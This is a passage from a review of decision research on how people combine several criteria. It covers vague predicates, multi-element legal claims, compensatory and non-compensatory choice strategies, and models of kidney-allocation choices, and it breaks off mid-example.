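A defender of degrees could say that a 7 sometimes means "I fully agree that this is half true". Ripley considers this possible but points out that people would then need another scale to express half-agreement. Alternatively, "near the square" might mean slightly different things at its two occurrences, so that the students weren't really accepting a contradiction. To test this, Ripley gave some of them the sentence "The circle both is and isn't near the square", in which the phrase occurs only once.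 Their highest ratings were no lower. This counts against the idea that "near" works like "you", whose reference can change between two occurrences but not within one. People might still judge the two halves one after the other and shift their standard in between. Ripley thinks borderline contradictions are simply true, which makes it puzzling that the highest ratings averaged 5.3 rather than 7.

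Not everyone accepted the contradictions. Fourteen students gave a 1 to all seven pairs, as classical logic would require.

### Do people assume a hidden boundary?

Separate evidence that people treat vague words as having sharp boundaries they don't know would make the threshold account more convincing. Bonini, Osherson and colleagues (1999) tried to provide such evidence in *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*. One of them, the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is a leading defender of the view that such boundaries exist.

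Researchers asked one group of Italian students for the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, and another group for the greatest height that makes it false. In one of their studies, the answers averaged 179.6 cm and 164.1 cm, a gap of about 15 cm. They found a similar gap for descriptions with a sharp boundary that most people don't know, such as being at least of average height among 30-year-old Italians. They concluded that people handle both kinds of description by staying a safe distance from a boundary whose location they are unsure of.

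Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, object that the question was ambiguous. Students were asked for the *smallest* height, but then had to fill in a height at or above which any man counts as tall. A student who thinks tallness begins at 170 cm can truthfully write 180 or even 200. With the original wording, Serchuk and colleagues also found gaps among Canadian students for "tall", "old" and "long". When they asked only for the smallest height at which a man still counts as tall, and reworded the other questions in the same way, the gaps for "old" and "long" disappeared and the one for "tall" reversed. They don't take this as support for a rival theory, because even the reworded question presupposes a precise boundary.

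They add that the similarity between the two kinds of description proves little, since the students may have understood "average height" vaguely. The line-up experiment is also some evidence against the ignorance account. People who thought there was a boundary but didn't know where it was should often have answered "can't tell", but fewer than 10% did when asked whether the man of 5′11″ was tall. Bonini and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit degrees of truth as well as hidden boundaries. They also asked about only one description at a time, so their data don't show how people combine several conditions.

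### Elements of a legal claim

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and the same standard applies to each element of the claim. Suppose a claim has two independent elements, each with a 60% probability of being true. Each element meets the standard, but the probability that both are true is only 36%. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem, and they disagree about what a court should do.

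These numbers are probabilities rather than degrees, so multiplying them is correct only if the elements are independent. If the first element guarantees the second, for example, the probability of both is the probability of the first. A juror who doesn't multiply may therefore be allowing for dependence, unless the experimenter has ruled it out.

*Paradoxes and Probabilities* (Irvine, 2024) reports four studies of how laypeople judge claims with several elements. In the first, 766 people read about Bill, who discovered a plumbing problem in a house he had bought from Steve. Steve had described the plumbing as "excellent". Some people considered two elements of fraud, such as whether Steve knew the statement was false and whether Bill reasonably believed it, and others considered four. Irvine also varied the strength of the evidence.

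Strong evidence raised the average probability that people gave to the whole claim from 53% to 82%. The number of elements made no detectable difference, with averages of 66% for two elements and 68% for four. If people multiplied the probabilities of the elements, four at 80% each would give 41%, compared with 64% for two. Irvine calculated that multiplication would have lowered the average by at least 3.8 points, and an equivalence test ruled out a drop of that size. The minimum rule also predicts some drop, because the weakest of four elements tends to be weaker than the weakest of two, while averaging predicts none. But everyone read the whole story, so they may have judged how convincing it was overall without combining the elements.

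The third study removed the story's details. It gave 251 people the probabilities of two elements, such as 40% and 90%, in each of 12 cases, and explained that the elements were independent and what that meant. Irvine then compared each person's 12 overall probabilities with the predictions of several rules and assigned the person to the closest rule. People whose judgments were on average more than 10 points away from every rule's predictions went into a separate category. The fourth study used phrases such as "somewhat likely" instead of numbers, and one group of 124 people translated the phrases into their own numbers before judging each claim.

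| Closest rule | Numbers, probability tutorial first (130 people) | Numbers, tutorial afterwards (121) | Phrases, tutorial first (124) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| Product | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Minimum | 11% | 5% | 13% |
| Maximum | 4% | 2% | 7% |
| One element only | 5% | 9% | 3% |
| None within 10 points | 13% | 23% | 11% |

Most people averaged, and the answers of those in the top row were typically within about four points of the exact average. Multiplication, which some reward models approximate when they combine criteria, was rare even though these people knew that the elements were independent. A 1978 experiment by Goldsmith, which Irvine describes, found a similar variety among Norwegian law students. Some averaged two probabilities, some leaned toward the higher one, and some toward the lower.

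Averaging also lets a strong element make up for one that fails. If two elements have probabilities of 40% and 90%, the average is 65%, which suggests a win for the plaintiff even though one required element is more likely false than true. In the third study, participants' win-or-lose verdicts agreed with their own overall probabilities in 11.2 of the 12 cases on average, but with the rule that both elements must pass in only 9.1, so the effect isn't just a matter of how people use a percentage scale.

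### What instruction changed

The tutorial explained probability and included a short quiz with a question about two coin flips. Irvine randomly assigned people to see it before or after the 12 cases. Seeing the tutorial first tripled the share who multiplied, from 5 of 121 people to 16 of 130, and reduced the share whose answers fitted no rule. Seeing it first had no detectable effect on the verdicts in the four cases where each element passed but the product fell below 50%. In both groups, about two thirds of people found for the plaintiff in all four of these cases.

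Legal wording had no detectable effect either. In the second study, one version of the instructions said the verdict should be for Bill if all the elements were more probably true than not. The other said he also had to prove the fraud as a whole. Bill won 57% of the time under the first version and 54% under the second. With only 93 participants, though, the study could have missed a small effect.

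Asking people for a number for each element made them more consistent. At the end of the fourth study, everyone translated the phrases into percentages, which allowed Irvine to classify all three groups in the same way. No rule came within 10 points for 42% of those who had given a number for each element as they went along, 57% of those who had judged only the whole claim, and 72% of those who had first decided yes or no on each element. Asking for separate numerical scores may therefore help create the regular strategy that an experimenter observes.

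People may also average less when they know what the conditions are about. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* reviews research on why people sometimes judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In one experiment it describes, participants chose the most probable of three descriptions of a person with a degree in violin performance: an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, and an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Participants thought the person was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, so averaging would favor the umbrella description. But of those who wrongly chose one of the longer descriptions, 83% chose the one with music lessons, which the violin degree supports.

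## Choosing between options with several attributes

Most of Irvine's participants averaged the elements of a legal claim, but they had to give every claim a number. Someone who only has to choose doesn't need an overall score. A shopper can drop every laptop above a price limit without asking how good those laptops are otherwise. Research on choice is therefore mostly a dispute about whether people trade attributes off, as an average or a product does, or use shortcuts that ignore some of the information. (An *attribute* here is the same thing as a criterion.)

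### Five strategies

Suppose a reader can choose among five chatbot answers and cares about brevity as well as accuracy and clarity. Five well-known strategies each pick a different one:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Weighted sum | Criteria at 0.5 or more | Strategy that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.73** | 2 | Weighted adding |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 | **3** | Tallying |
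| X | **0.90** | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 2 | Lexicographic choice |
| W | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 2 | Elimination by aspects |
| V | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 2 | Cut-off, then trade-offs |

- *Weighted adding* multiplies each degree by the importance of the criterion and sums the results. The weights here are 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for clarity and 0.2 for brevity.
- *Tallying* counts the criteria on which an answer is good enough and ignores their importance.
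- *Lexicographic choice* takes the best answer on the most important criterion and looks at the next criterion only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words.
- *Elimination by aspects* picks a feature, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. If the reader first demands an accuracy of at least 0.7, Y drops out, and a demand for a brevity of at least 0.7 then leaves only W. In the original version, which Amos Tversky published in 1972, chance determines which feature comes up next, and important features come up more often. Had a clarity of at least 0.8 come up first, U would have won.
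- *A cut-off followed by trade-offs* discards everything below a minimum level on any criterion and applies weighted adding to the rest. With a minimum of 0.4, only V and Y survive, and V has the higher sum.

Weighted adding and tallying are *compensatory* strategies, while lexicographic choice and elimination by aspects are *non-compensatory*. If a reader using a non-compensatory strategy rejects an answer for inaccuracy, the answer's clarity cannot make up for it.

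A *conjunctive* rule requires every criterion to reach some minimum level. If the level is the same for all criteria, an option passes exactly when its lowest degree reaches that level, so the rule is a yes-or-no version of the minimum rule. Unlike the minimum rule, it gives an option that has passed no further credit for doing better on its weakest criterion. In 1970 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed approximating conjunctive judgements with a weighted product, which is low whenever any one degree is close to zero.

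People can also accept an option that meets any one of several sets of criteria, even if it doesn't meet the others. Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009), in *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*, give the example of a buyer who would consider either a hybrid that seats five or a sporty sedan that handles very well.

### Which products people consider at all

Much of the evidence for cut-offs comes from marketing. The American market has more than 350 car models, and a typical buyer seriously considers five or six, which marketing researchers call the buyer's *consideration set*. Keeping the set small makes sense because looking into one more car is worthwhile only if the expected improvement in the final choice outweighs the effort. But it can also exclude good products. Hauser and colleagues report that Buick tied with Lexus at the top of a dependability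 ranking in 2008, yet almost two thirds of Californian consumers rejected cars from Buick's parent company, General Motors, without evaluating them.

Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, looked for evidence of cut-offs in people's final choices. Their 302 participants saw 12 sets of six cameras, described by eight attributes, and chose one camera or none from each set. In their model, each person discards the cameras that fail a personal cut-off and then trades off the attributes of the rest. Gilbride and Allenby estimated that 92% of the participants screened on at least one attribute.

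That percentage is less certain than it sounds. Wamhoff and Baumgartner (2021), in *A CBC-approach accounting to screening from both sides*, fitted the conjunctive version of the model to the same camera data and found that about 72% screened. They also used it to predict two choices per person that they had left out of the fitting. The model with cut-offs got 45.6% right, compared with 44.2% for a model without them and 14% for guessing among six cameras and "none". Cut-offs helped somewhat more with smartphones (62.0% compared with 58.2%) and about as little with printers (58.5% compared with 56.3%).

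Models that predict almost equally well can describe people's preferences quite differently. When Wamhoff and Baumgartner also allowed for upper cut-offs, their model implied that about two thirds of the camera participants rejected cameras for being too cheap, presumably because they doubted the quality. The version with only lower cut-offs had implied that people slightly preferred the more expensive of the cameras that passed. With both kinds of cut-off, they preferred the cheaper ones, as they did in the version with no cut-offs. The hit rates of all three versions were within 1.4 percentage points of each other.

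In a study published in 2010, Hauser and four colleagues measured consideration directly instead of inferring it from final choices. Dzyabura, one of the colleagues, describes the study in a doctoral thesis, *Essays on Modeling and Measurement of Consumers' Decision Strategies* (2012). The researchers showed people in Germany 32 handheld GPS devices that varied on 16 features and asked which ones they would consider buying. To encourage honest answers, they entered participants in a lottery for one of the devices they had picked. After some brain-teasers to clear their memory, participants did the same for 32 new devices. The final sample was 580 people across five versions of the task. In the main version, people considered about eight devices on average.

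The researchers fitted various rules to each person's answers about the original devices and used them to predict the answers about the new ones. Rules like that of the car buyer with two acceptable combinations predicted best, although one of the two fitting methods gave only 7% of participants a rule with more than one combination. An additive model's share of correct predictions was within one or two percentage points of theirs. But that share is a weak test, because people rejected most devices, and predicting that they would consider none was right 77.5% of the time. On a measure that gives no credit for always predicting rejection, the additive model was significantly worse.

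Additive models can also produce the same choices as shortcuts. If four yes-or-no features have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each weight is larger than all the lower ones combined, so weighted adding gives the same choices as lexicographic choice. To exclude such cases, researchers can fit an additive model in which no feature is more than, say, four times as important as another. In the GPS study, this restricted model predicted worse than the unrestricted one, which suggests that the unrestricted model did well partly because it could reproduce choices based on cut-offs.

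The difference matters when a company changes the product. Hauser and colleagues report that the additive model estimated an average preference for Magellan over Garmin, so it predicted that switching a device from Garmin to Magellan would increase its market share. According to the model with cut-offs, brand made no difference to 88% of the participants, and 82% of the rest would consider only Garmin, so the same switch would lose customers. The additive model also predicted that a brighter display for an extra $50 would raise market share by 11%. The model with cut-offs predicted 2%, because the people who insisted on a bright display also tended to reject high prices.

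People's own accounts of how they decide also suggest that they use shortcuts. In interviews that preceded the GPS study, 38 car buyers talked through which of 100 real cars they would consider, and independent judges classified 76% of the buyers as using non-compensatory rules. But with so many cars to get through, most buyers spent less than five seconds on each. Hauser and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the GPS task to favor such rules.

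Cut-offs can be combined with trade-offs. In *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models* (2006), Gilbride and Allenby used data from a commercial survey to compare pure elimination by aspects with screening followed by trade-offs. They report that the combination fitted the data better.

### Why additive models predict so well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that an additive model, which takes a weighted sum of the criteria, often predicts well even if nobody has chosen the weights carefully. Equal weights are often good enough, provided that each criterion counts in the right direction.

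Suppose a person's true weights on three criteria are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a researcher uses equal weights instead. If the criteria are independent and have equal variance, the two weighted sums have a correlation of 0.94. In practice, options that are good on one criterion are often good on the others. If each pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.98, because an option that is good on everything scores well under any sensible weights.

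Much the same holds when the person isn't adding at all. Take two degrees, $x$ and $y$, drawn independently and evenly from the range 0 to 1. The correlation between the product and the sum is then

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(xy,\; x+y)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(xy)\,\text{Var}(x+y)}} = \frac{1/12}{\sqrt{7/144 \times 1/6}} \approx 0.93.$$

Squaring this correlation gives 6/7, so a plain sum explains 86% of the variation in the judgements of someone who always multiplies, and 75% for someone who always takes the minimum. Both figures use untransformed degrees, and transforming them could improve the fit further. A researcher who finds that an additive model explains 80% of the variation in people's judgements has therefore learned little about whether they add.

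An additive model fits less well when the options force people to choose between strengths. If every answer's accuracy and clarity add up to 1.1, the sum gives all the answers the same score, while the product ranges from 0.10 (for degrees of 1 and 0.1) to 0.30 (for 0.55 on both). An additive model can therefore fit very well overall and still fail on the comparisons that require a trade-off.

### Tests of whether people combine attributes

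Instead of comparing overall fit, a researcher can look for a pattern of choices that a particular strategy can't produce. Birnbaum and LaCroix (2008), in *Dimension integration*, did this with 260 undergraduates, who chose between a sure $50 and gambles with two equally likely prizes:

| Gamble | Took the sure $50 |
|---|---|
| $51 or $0 | 93% |
| $51 or $40 | 82% |
| $80 or $0 | 79% |
| $80 or $40 | 19% |

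Raising only the lower prize or only the higher prize changed few people's minds, but raising both made most people take the gamble.

People who look at one attribute at a time can't show this pattern. Suppose Eva compares the lower prizes first and moves on to the higher prizes only if the difference seems too small to matter. If a $10 difference matters to her, she takes the sure $50 in all four cases. If $10 is too small but $50 isn't, she takes the gamble whenever its lower prize is $40, including the gamble on $51 or $40. She can't reject both half-improved gambles and accept the one with both improvements, and the same is true if she compares the higher prizes first. This strategy, in which small differences count as ties, is called a *lexicographic semi-order*.

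A mixture of people who each use one of these strategies doesn't explain the results either. In such a mixture, the falls from 93% to 82% and from 93% to 79% would come from two separate groups, of 11% and 14%. That would leave 68% who take the sure $50 even against the best gamble, but only 19% did.

Some of the odd patterns could still be slips. Birnbaum and LaCroix therefore also gave everyone a slightly altered version of each choice, and used the reversals to estimate how often people chose against their real preference. After this correction, they estimated that 80% of participants truly had the pattern in which only the joint improvement changes the choice, and that at most 15% had a pattern that a lexicographic semi-order could produce. In another series, with gambles on $60 or $95 and lower prizes of $0 or $30, the figures were 52% and about 41%, so the share who visibly combine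 attributes depends a good deal on the amounts. But the 41% may include people who weigh both prizes and dislike risk so much that they always take the sure money.

Birnbaum and LaCroix mainly wanted to test the *priority heuristic*, a fixed lexicographic procedure that Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006. It predicts that people will take the sure $50 in all four cases, which matches the majority choice in three of them. But only about 6% of participants truly had the predicted pattern of choices. Scoring a strategy on each choice separately can therefore make it look much more common than it is.

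The experiment rules out one-attribute-at-a-time comparison for most of the participants, but not cut-offs. Someone who accepts a gamble only if the lower prize is at least $30 and the higher one is at least $80 would reject the first three gambles in the table and accept the last, without trading anything off. To tell this person from someone who adds, an experimenter would have to offer a gamble with a lower prize of $0 and a much larger higher prize. Only the person who adds would accept once the higher prize was large enough.

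Gambles also differ from quality criteria in having a textbook rule, expected value, which multiplies each prize by its probability and adds the results. The four gambles in the table have expected values of $25.50, $45.50, $40 and $60, so anyone who calculates these and compares them with $50 will show the majority pattern. Birnbaum reports signs from separate experiments that people multiply probability by prize. This is reasonable, since halving the chance of a prize halves its average payout. There is no similar reason for halving an answer's clarity to halve the value of its accuracy, so the finding gives little support to the product rule for such criteria.

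Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, used a different task, which also has a correct solution. They asked 128 people to choose between two stocks 60 times, using plus and minus signs from four experts. Participants also saw how often each expert had been right. In one case, two experts had been right 87 times out of 100. One of them rated both stocks positively and the other favored stock A, while the remaining two experts, who had been right 76 and 60 times, favored stock B. Tallying picks B, by three plus signs to two. Lexicographic choice picks A, because the best expert who distinguishes between the stocks favors it. Weighted adding also picks A, but narrowly. An expert who guesses is right half the time, so the weights are the success rates minus 0.5, which gives 0.37 for A against 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36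 for B.

Forst and Glöckner compared these strategies with a *parallel constraint satisfaction* model, a small network with a node for each expert and each stock. Plus signs create positive links between experts and stocks, and minus signs create negative links. Activation flows through the links in both directions, so as one stock gains more activation than the other, the experts who favor it gain influence and the others lose it. Once the network settles, the stock with the higher activation is the predicted choice. The number of rounds the network needs to settle predicts how long a person will take to decide, and the final gap in activation between the stocks predicts the person's confidence.

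Choices alone could hardly separate the models, since each matched between 81% and 93% of a person's choices on average. Forst and Glöckner therefore also used decision times and confidence ratings. The network model fitted best for 59% of the participants, weighted adding for 28%, and the two simpler strategies for 13% together. People took longer when the experts conflicted, although the amount of information was always the same, which is hard to explain if they were doing a fixed series of sums. But the network's advantage over weighted adding is modest. Its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.25 with a person's decision times, and weighted adding predicted confidence about as well.

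The more important result for how people combine criteria is that the two models that use and weight all the information account for 87% of the participants. The network model adds a complication, because if people revise their view of the evidence to suit the option that is ahead, as earlier experiments suggest they do, the degrees change during the choice. An experimenter who asks for them afterwards will then find that the chosen option looks better on every criterion than it did at the start.

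### When people change strategy

The shopping studies and the stock experiment may both be right, because people adapt to the task. Payne, Bettman and Johnson argue this in *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), where they say that people balance accuracy against effort when they pick a strategy. In 1988, they had simulated a range of strategies to see which worked best under which conditions, and then tracked what information people looked at. No shortcut did well in every condition, and people's behavior corresponded fairly closely to the strategies that the simulation had identified as efficient.

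**Number of options.** Hauser and colleagues list many products and many features among the conditions that favor shortcuts. In March 2009 the website of the electronics chain Best Buy offered 181 flat-panel televisions, and scoring each of them on every feature would take hours. Few alternatives, novel products and a final decision among products that have already passed a screen all favor trade-offs. The same buyer can thus use cut-offs on Monday and weigh up the last three televisions on Friday. Forst and Glöckner's participants only ever had two stocks to compare, so their results say little about how people handle 181 televisions. (Shortcuts aren't confined to shopping, as researchers have also reported them in moral choices such as who should receive a kidney.)

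When time was short in the simulation by Payne and colleagues, several shortcuts were clearly more accurate than the full weighing procedure. A likely reason is that someone who runs out of time halfway through a long calculation may know nothing about the remaining options, whereas someone who compares all the options on the most important attribute at least has a sensible favorite. In the accompanying experiments, people adapted to time pressure.

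Being told to hurry may not have the same effect as a deadline. Forst and Glöckner asked half their participants to decide intuitively and as fast as possible, and the other half to take their time. The hurried group took 5.6 seconds per choice instead of 9.2 and was right 87% of the time instead of 91%. But the mix of strategies didn't differ detectably between the groups. With only two options and eight plus or minus signs on the screen, five or six seconds may be enough to take everything into account.

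The way information is displayed can affect which strategy people use. Forst and Glöckner showed all the information in the stock experiment at once, in a small table with the most reliable expert at the top, so that people wouldn't have to search for it. Stopping early saves more work when each piece of information takes effort to find, and a lexicographic strategy includes a rule for when to stop. Shopping websites encourage cut-offs more directly, with filters for price, brand and screen size. The form of the question matters too. Hauser and colleagues report that people end up with smaller consideration sets when they mark the products they would consider than when they mark the ones they would reject, although the rules they use don't seem to change dramatically.

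When someone compares two chatbot answers, the small number of options favors trade-offs, but there is no table showing how accurate and clear each answer is. The person has to read each answer, and perhaps check it, to find out. A reader who finds a serious error in the first paragraph may reject the answer without learning how clear the rest is.

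## Kidney allocation choices and models of how people make them

Suppose two patients need a kidney transplant and only one kidney is available. Several overlapping teams, mostly at Duke University and Carnegie Mellon University, have studied how laypeople make this choice. They interviewed some people, had others make hundreds of choices, and fitted competing models to those choices. They want to know whether an AI system that helps allocate kidneys could follow people's moral views. Combining the patients' features, such as years on the waiting list, is the same problem as combining degrees from 0 to 1, although the features aren't measured on that scale.

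### What people said in interviews

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public. The participants imagined that they were helping a hospital committee write rules for kidney allocation. They discussed which features should count, then chose between two patients three times and explained why. One of the pairs was:

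| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | underweight | obese |

Twelve participants chose A. One participant who chose B found the decision very hard and based it on the years of life gained. Another thought the advantages on each side canceled out and chose A, who had waited longer. Someone else chose A because A had a dependent, and ten more years would be long enough for a child to grow up. These last two participants chose A for unrelated reasons, so a record of the choices alone wouldn't distinguish them.

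Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before comparing patients. Three cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One of them compared a parent of one child with a parent of two and said, "I think the suffering is enormous in both situations." Four counted time on the waiting list only when it was between five and ten years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live that long on average.

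Seven participants ignored or played down features on which the patients differed only slightly. In difficult cases, eight chose by a single important feature and four gave each patient points. One of these four counted three advantages for one patient and two for the other, then said that two of the three, dependents and years of life, deserved more weight. Two participants counted dependents only if the patient or the children were young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise alike.

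Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models, which give each feature a fixed weight, fit such reasoning badly. That seems right, but other additive models can handle some of these rules. For example, an additive model can represent someone who treats dependents as all or nothing by giving 0 points for no dependents and 1 point for one or more. The rule about young children is an interaction, which no additive model can capture. The rule about small differences is even harder to model because it depends on both patients at once.

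### How stable the choices are

The main set of choices comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). They asked people to make 60 kidney allocation choices in each of ten sessions over two weeks. In Study One, the patients differed in decades of life gained, child dependents, drinks per day before diagnosis, and past serious crimes. Study Two used five features, including years waiting and obesity. The analysis covers the 19 people in Study One and the 52 in Study Two who answered at least 300 questions.

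Six pairs came up again in every session, with the layout shuffled to disguise them. When a pair was easy, Study Two participants chose the same patient about 99% of the time. For the three pairs that divided people, including the one in the table above, the average was 86% to 88%. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues then estimated how much weight each person gave each feature and used the weights to score the patients. For the three divisive pairs, the closer a person's two scores were, the less stable their answers (the gap and stability had a correlation of 0.43). People also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, so haste probably does not explain the instability. Unstable answers on close calls make it harder to identify a combination rule, because different rules are most likely to disagree on those cases.

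Stability also limits how accurate a model can be. If a person picks patient A in 86% of repetitions, a model can do no better than always predicting A, which is right 86% of the time. Across the six repeated pairs, the limit was about 96% in Study One and 93% in Study Two. The limit may differ for the other pairs, which the researchers generated at random.

People may change their rule between sessions as well as waver. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, not much more than the 73% for models of different people. Part of the disagreement is because 60 choices are too few to estimate a model precisely. Even when simulated people followed one fixed rule perfectly, two models of the same person agreed on only 89% of pairs.

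*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study with eight features and analyzes 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, these people changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The half with the more stable answers relied increasingly on their most important feature over the sessions. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought, and it isn't possible to tell which from their choices. Either way, a single model fitted to all of a person's sessions may be averaging over several rules.

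### A model in two stages

Cousins and colleagues wanted a model that reaches its answer the way a person does, partly to earn people's trust. An interviewee had worried that AI systems "don't think like me". *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports a survey in which many users called it "essential" that an AI system reason as they do when its rationale matters to them.

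In the first stage of the model, a curve turns each feature into points. The curve for dependents might jump between 0 and 1 and then stay flat, which would represent the any-or-none rule from the interviews. The researchers fit the curves to one person's choices and require each to go only up or only down. In the second stage, the model adds up each patient's points and compares the totals. If the patients have values $x_i$ and $y_i$ on feature $i$, and $h_i$ is the curve for that feature, then

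$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \big[h_i(x_i) - h_i(y_i)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference in points into a probability. With the usual logistic function for $\sigma$, this is a Bradley–Terry model.

Cousins and colleagues derive this form from axioms about choice probabilities:

1. The order in which the two patients appear makes no difference.
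2. The probability of choosing A over C can be calculated from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
3. For any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second patient against whom the first would be chosen with that probability.
4. If two changes affect different features of a patient, the effect of making both can be calculated from the effects of making each alone.
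5. The fourth axiom holds for all features outside a certain set, called the condition features.

The first three axioms imply that each patient has a single score and that the probability depends only on the difference between scores. Adding the fourth splits the score into one curve per feature, which makes the model additive. Replacing the fourth with the weaker fifth axiom allows interactions, because the curves can then depend on the condition features. For example, years of life gained might count heavily for a patient without dependents and hardly at all for one with dependents. If the fourth axiom holds, and if every curve is a straight line and $\sigma$ is logistic, the model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the patients' features.

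The fourth axiom rules out the minimum rule. Suppose an answer scores 0.3 on both accuracy and clarity. Under the minimum rule, raising only one of these scores has no effect, so the changed answer is as likely to be chosen as the original. Raising both to 0.9 helps more than raising both to 0.5, but the separate changes have no effect in either case, so the joint effect can't be calculated from them. The fifth axiom permits the nested rule accuracy × (clarity + brevity), with accuracy as the condition feature.

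The axioms support the model less than they may seem to, because the derivation shows how a person who satisfied them would choose, but not that the participants satisfied them. Cousins and colleagues don't assume that the fourth and fifth always hold, and they describe the first three as prescriptive. They say that the axioms characterize an "ideal" process and that real people sometimes violate the first two. The third can't literally hold in Study One, where there are only 81 possible patients.

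The idea that people compare two scores also rules out little on its own. Cousins and colleagues prove that, if one can list all the possible patients, any pattern of choices that satisfies the first axiom fits this description, however inconsistent it is. They give each patient a different power of 2 as a score. The difference between two scores then identifies both patients, so a function of that difference can return whatever probability the pattern requires for that pair.

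### How well the model predicts

To test the model, Cousins and colleagues used the choices of 15 people from Study One and 40 from Study Two, leaving out the repeated pairs. They fitted each model to 70% of a person's choices and predicted the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. They also invented five decision-makers who followed rules like those from the interviews, and simulated 1,000 choices for each. The average accuracies were:

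| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) | Simulated (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Generalized additive model | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Bradley–Terry with a neural scorer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The two-stage model and logistic regression predict real choices about equally well. With about 100 test choices per person in Study Two, a difference of 0.01 in accuracy amounts to one choice per person. Logistic regression is the special case of the two-stage model with straight lines and no interactions, so the curves and interactions added almost nothing to the predictions. People's inconsistency may cap accuracy only a few points higher, which would leave little room for improvement.

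The two models do perform differently on the simulated decision-makers, with the learned-curve model scoring 0.89 and the logistic model 0.85. One simulated decision-maker gave a point for more years of life gained, a point for having any dependents and a point for more than six years on the waiting list, with some random noise. The learned curves had both thresholds in the right places, which the logistic model can't do, so the method can recover thresholds when people use them. But a generalized additive model, an older method that also fits a curve to each feature, did nearly as well on the simulated choices, at 0.88.

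The score of 0.78 in the last row is for a baseline that Cousins and colleagues label Bradley–Terry. According to their appendix, it gets its scores from a two-layer neural network. In Study Two, that network had only about 230 choices per person to learn from, while 2,400 different patients were possible. Logistic regression on feature differences is also a Bradley–Terry model, with weighted sums as its scores, as the equations in Boerstler and colleagues' paper show. The 0.78 therefore doesn't show that Bradley–Terry models fail in general.

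The baseline's low score probably has more to do with how Cousins and colleagues trained it than with the Bradley–Terry formula. In the larger study by Keswani and colleagues, a Bradley–Terry model with a neural scorer predicted about as well as an ordinary neural network. Lack of data probably doesn't fully explain the low score either, since the same baseline reached only 0.77 on the simulated decision-makers, with about 700 training choices for each.

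### What the curves show about one person

If the models are about equally accurate, the case for the two-stage model has to rest on the curves. Cousins and colleagues show the curves for P4, a Study One participant whose choices were harder to predict than most. The two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's choices correctly, logistic regression 76% and a decision tree 70%. According to the curves, P4 cared mainly about dependents and drinking and largely ignored past crimes. Having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one. Decades of life gained counted only for patients without dependents.

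This resembles what people said in the interviews. But P4 wasn't asked to explain the choices, so there is no explanation to compare the curves with. The fitting procedure also favors finding some interaction. The researchers tried each feature in turn as the condition feature and kept the one that predicted best. They don't describe an option to fit the model without a condition feature, although a small penalty discourages the curves from changing with the condition.

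The curves make a testable prediction. Suppose two patients each have one dependent, drink the same amount and have the same criminal record, but one would gain three decades of life and the other only one decade. If the curves are right, P4 should be nearly indifferent between them, which would be surprising. The logistic model predicts a preference for the patient who would gain more, if its weight for years gained is positive. Only about 1 in 60 of the random pairs in Study One consist of patients who have dependents and differ solely in decades gained, so a typical participant saw about six. A follow-up session could have consisted mostly of such pairs.

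### Rules the model can't represent

Some of the rules from the interviews don't fit the two-stage model at all. Suppose someone ignores a difference of two years on the waiting list but not one of four. To match this, the model has to give 3 and 5 years the same points, and 5 and 7 years the same points. But then 3 and 7 years also get the same points, so a difference that matters to the person has no effect in the model. This happens because each curve applies to one patient at a time, whereas the person is looking at the gap between two patients. The interviewee who gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar was also comparing the two patients.

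Pure tallying causes a related problem. Suppose a person counts how many features favor each patient, and three patients have these values:

| | Dependents | Decades of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cleo | 1 | 3 | 2 |

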